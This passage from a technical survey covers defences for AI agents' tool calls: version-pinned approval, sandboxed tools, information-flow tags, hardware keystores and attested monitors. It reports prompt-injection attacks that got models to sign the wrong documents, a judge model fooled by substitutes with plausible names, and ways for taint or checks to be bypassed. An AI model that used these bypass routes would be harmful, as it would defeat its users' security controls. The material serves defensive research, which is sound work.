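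Even a complete tool call may not determine its effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a call that creates a code repository and specifies only its name. Version 1.4 of GitHub's tool server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If the server switches from version 1.4 to 1.3 while the call waits for approval, a request for a private repository produces a public one, even though the call's words and tags haven't changed.

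The change also may not appear in the tool's description. One version of a database tool altered data in its read-only mode, and a later version, whose relevant description was unchanged, refused the same call. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool, Kim and Kang changed the tool's default recipient while calls were waiting. All 12 waiting calls had the new effect.

Their solution records which version the model saw when it wrote the call. The call may then run only on that version or on one replacement, and only if an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this particular call will still have a permitted effect. They compared this with simpler rules on six waiting calls, three of which the new version would have made public:

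| Rule | Private calls completed | Public calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Approve the whole new version | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Check each call against the new version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Email has the same weakness. A message to a staff mailing list is harmless until someone adds an outsider to the list, and nothing in the message shows that the list has changed.

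Tools may also have effects that their descriptions omit. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a tool that writes a file and reports the file's size to an outside service. They propose analysing a tool's source code to list everything the tool might do. The agent's software would check this list before each call.

The analysis alone is too cautious, because it can show that a tool writes files but not which file it will write on a given call. Developers therefore wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, and the agent's software sends the sandbox a policy with every call. The analysis confirms that every such operation has a sandbox and that the tool's code cannot alter the policy.

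In three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, this combination was correct in all six cases. Source-code analysis alone was correct in five, and a single sandbox around the whole tool server was correct in three. The test was small, and Adam and colleagues assumed that a correct policy already existed for each call. Their analysis works on tools written in Rust and cannot examine the shell commands, databases or web services a tool uses. It could show that an email tool contacts only the mail server, but not what the mail server does next.

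### One policy written twice

To see how the two levels connect, take this policy for the vendor example: trusted data must determine the recipient and the decision to send, and the recipient must be allowed to read everything that shaped the email. As a rule on tool calls, it is short:

```
send_email(to, body) is allowed only if
  label(to) ⊔ label(call) is trusted, and
  to is in readers(label(to) ⊔ label(body) ⊔ label(call))
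```

Here `label(call)` covers whatever influenced the decision to send the email. On the tagged processor, the same policy needs three rules. Let *p* be the tag on the program counter, *t* the join of the tags on the words of the address, and Out(*r*) a tag for memory that holds an email to recipient *r*:

```
open email:  allowed only if t ⊔ p is trusted
             and r is in readers(t ⊔ p);
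             the new memory gets the tag Out(r)

store:       (p, –, a, v, Out(r)) ⇒ (p, Out(r))
             only if r is in readers(a ⊔ v ⊔ p)

send email:  allowed only if p is trusted
             and r is in readers(p)
```

In the store rule, *a* is the tag on the memory address and *v* is the tag on the word the program is storing. This is the only rule for an ordinary instruction. The gate handles opening and sending, because the processor cannot determine where an email begins or who will receive it. The word-level policy works only after trusted software supplies those facts.

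Suppose the user asks the agent to email the vendor a thank-you note, and a bug copies the internal file into the body. The vendor is not on the staff, so the processor blocks the file's first word. The rule on tool calls would also block the email, but only once it was finished.

If the word rules allow an email, the rule on tool calls should allow it too. For the body, the argument takes three steps:

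1. The store rule ensures that *r* may read every word the program put in the body.
2. Joining labels intersects their sets of readers, so *r* is also in the set of readers for all the words together.
3. If the words' tags are at least as restrictive as the label on the body, then *r* may read the body.

The processor can stop a program that the rule on tool calls would allow, and backward refinement permits this. For example, if a program would write an internal figure into a draft and then delete it before sending, the processor stops the program at the first write, although the rule would allow the final version.

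### What a connecting proof must assume

The third step depends on tags that are never too permissive, and the losses described earlier show how hard that is to ensure. A full proof would need at least these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the vendor example |
|---|---|
| The first tags are correct | The tagger marks the vendor's document as trusted |
| The processor and its trusted software apply the rules correctly | A bug in the miss handler drops a tag |
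| Data that has lost its tags gets back a label at least as restrictive | A saved note about the document returns as trusted |
| Each model reply depends only on its own request | The model server mixes two contexts |
| The gate and the mail server divide the message into fields in the same way | The mail server treats part of the body as a second recipient |
| No email can leave by another route | The agent runs a program that contacts the mail server directly |
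| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the effect | An outsider joins a mailing list after the gate approves the message |

Existing proofs cover parts of the second row for simplified processors. Santos-Grueiro states similar conditions for CXI, including complete records of what influenced each field and a check on every route to an outside effect. These conditions cover tool calls but not how the records relate to words in memory. There appears to be no proof of the third and fifth rows, which connect words in memory to tool calls, in either the processor work or the tool-call work.

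The PUMP makes the last row harder to satisfy because it caches rules. If someone leaves the staff, a cached rule will keep allowing internal data in emails to that person until trusted software removes it.

A proof of noninterference would also have to account for randomness, because a language model can give different replies to the same request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the guarantee for FIDES assumes a model that always gives the same reply to the same request. For a real model, the proof would have to show that changing a secret does not change the probability of any public output.

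### What hardware adds to a software monitor

Word tags would protect the labels from bugs in the agent's own software, as in the case of the quoted error message. A developer can get much of that protection more simply by handling the vendor's document in a separate process and labeling everything the process produces, as LoStar does. Word tags are more useful when one process has to handle trusted and untrusted data together and then separate them again.

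Hardware can also protect a secret key. A hardware keystore is a chip that holds a private key and returns only the signatures made with it, so software can use the key but cannot copy it. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested whether this is enough when an agent can request signatures. They used three language models that tend to follow injected instructions. For attacks that aimed to get a document signed, they kept the keystore and turned off all the software checks. For attacks that aimed to steal the key, they compared the keystore with an ordinary key file:

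| Aim of the attack | Protection in the first test | Successes in the first test | Successes with the keystore and all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the wrong document | Keystore only | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign an extra document first | Keystore only | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Steal the key | None | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |

The keystore prevents theft of the key because there is no key file to read. But with the keystore alone, 18 of 108 attempts to misuse the key succeeded. The hardware restricts where the key can be, but it signs any request that arrives through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio ran these tests on a software imitation of a keystore and used a real chip only to check that the system worked with one. Using an imitation hardly affects the result, since the attacks that succeeded against the keystore did not need to extract the key.

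In the most effective software check, the user or a trusted program registers a fingerprint of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything from outside, and the system refuses to sign any other document. If nobody knows the document in advance, a person has to approve the signature. The system also uses a language model as a judge, but that was much less reliable. The judge blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a document with an unrelated name, but none of the attempts where the substitute had a plausible name.

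The same principle applies to the vendor example. The user can choose the recipient before the agent opens the vendor's document, though nobody can choose the text of the summary in advance. A keystore could help block other ways of sending email. If the mail server accepted only messages signed with a key that the gate controlled, a program that bypassed the gate could not send email through that server.

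The signing system also shows how easily taint disappears. It marks a session as tainted when the agent fetches a web page, but if the agent saved the page to a file and read it back, the text would count as clean. The prototype avoids this only because its agent has no tool for writing files.

A company that uses someone else's server may also want evidence that the gateway and the gate are running there. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The environment can also sign a statement of which code it loaded, which is called attestation. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses this to let regulators check an agent's behaviour without seeing the model's weights.

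Before the agent starts, a planning model that receives only the user's prompt lists the expected tool calls and the system calls they need. A monitor compares each proposed action with the list and records its decision in a log, and the hardware signs a summary of the log. In 100 tests of forbidden system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74 per cent. Many of the others came from inside a tool's code, where the monitor could not detect them. Adding restrictions in the operating system stopped all the calls. The checks and signatures added less than 1 per cent to running time, not counting the overhead of using the protected hardware.

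KNOX requires each tool call to match the plan exactly, including its arguments. Applied literally, this rule would block the summary email, because the planner cannot include the summary's text in a plan written before the document is read. The tests used tools that returned placeholder text, so they did not measure how much useful work the rule would prevent. Duddu and colleagues consider blocking acceptable because KNOX is meant for testing an agent before release.

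The signed statement covers the code that the machine loaded at the start, but does not directly confirm that KNOX installed the system-call restrictions for a particular prompt. In the combined design, attestation could likewise show that the expected gateway and gate had loaded, but not that the tagger had labelled the vendor's document correctly. The Intel and Nvidia chips that KNOX uses have no provenance tags, so the design would need a processor with both attestation and programmable word tags.
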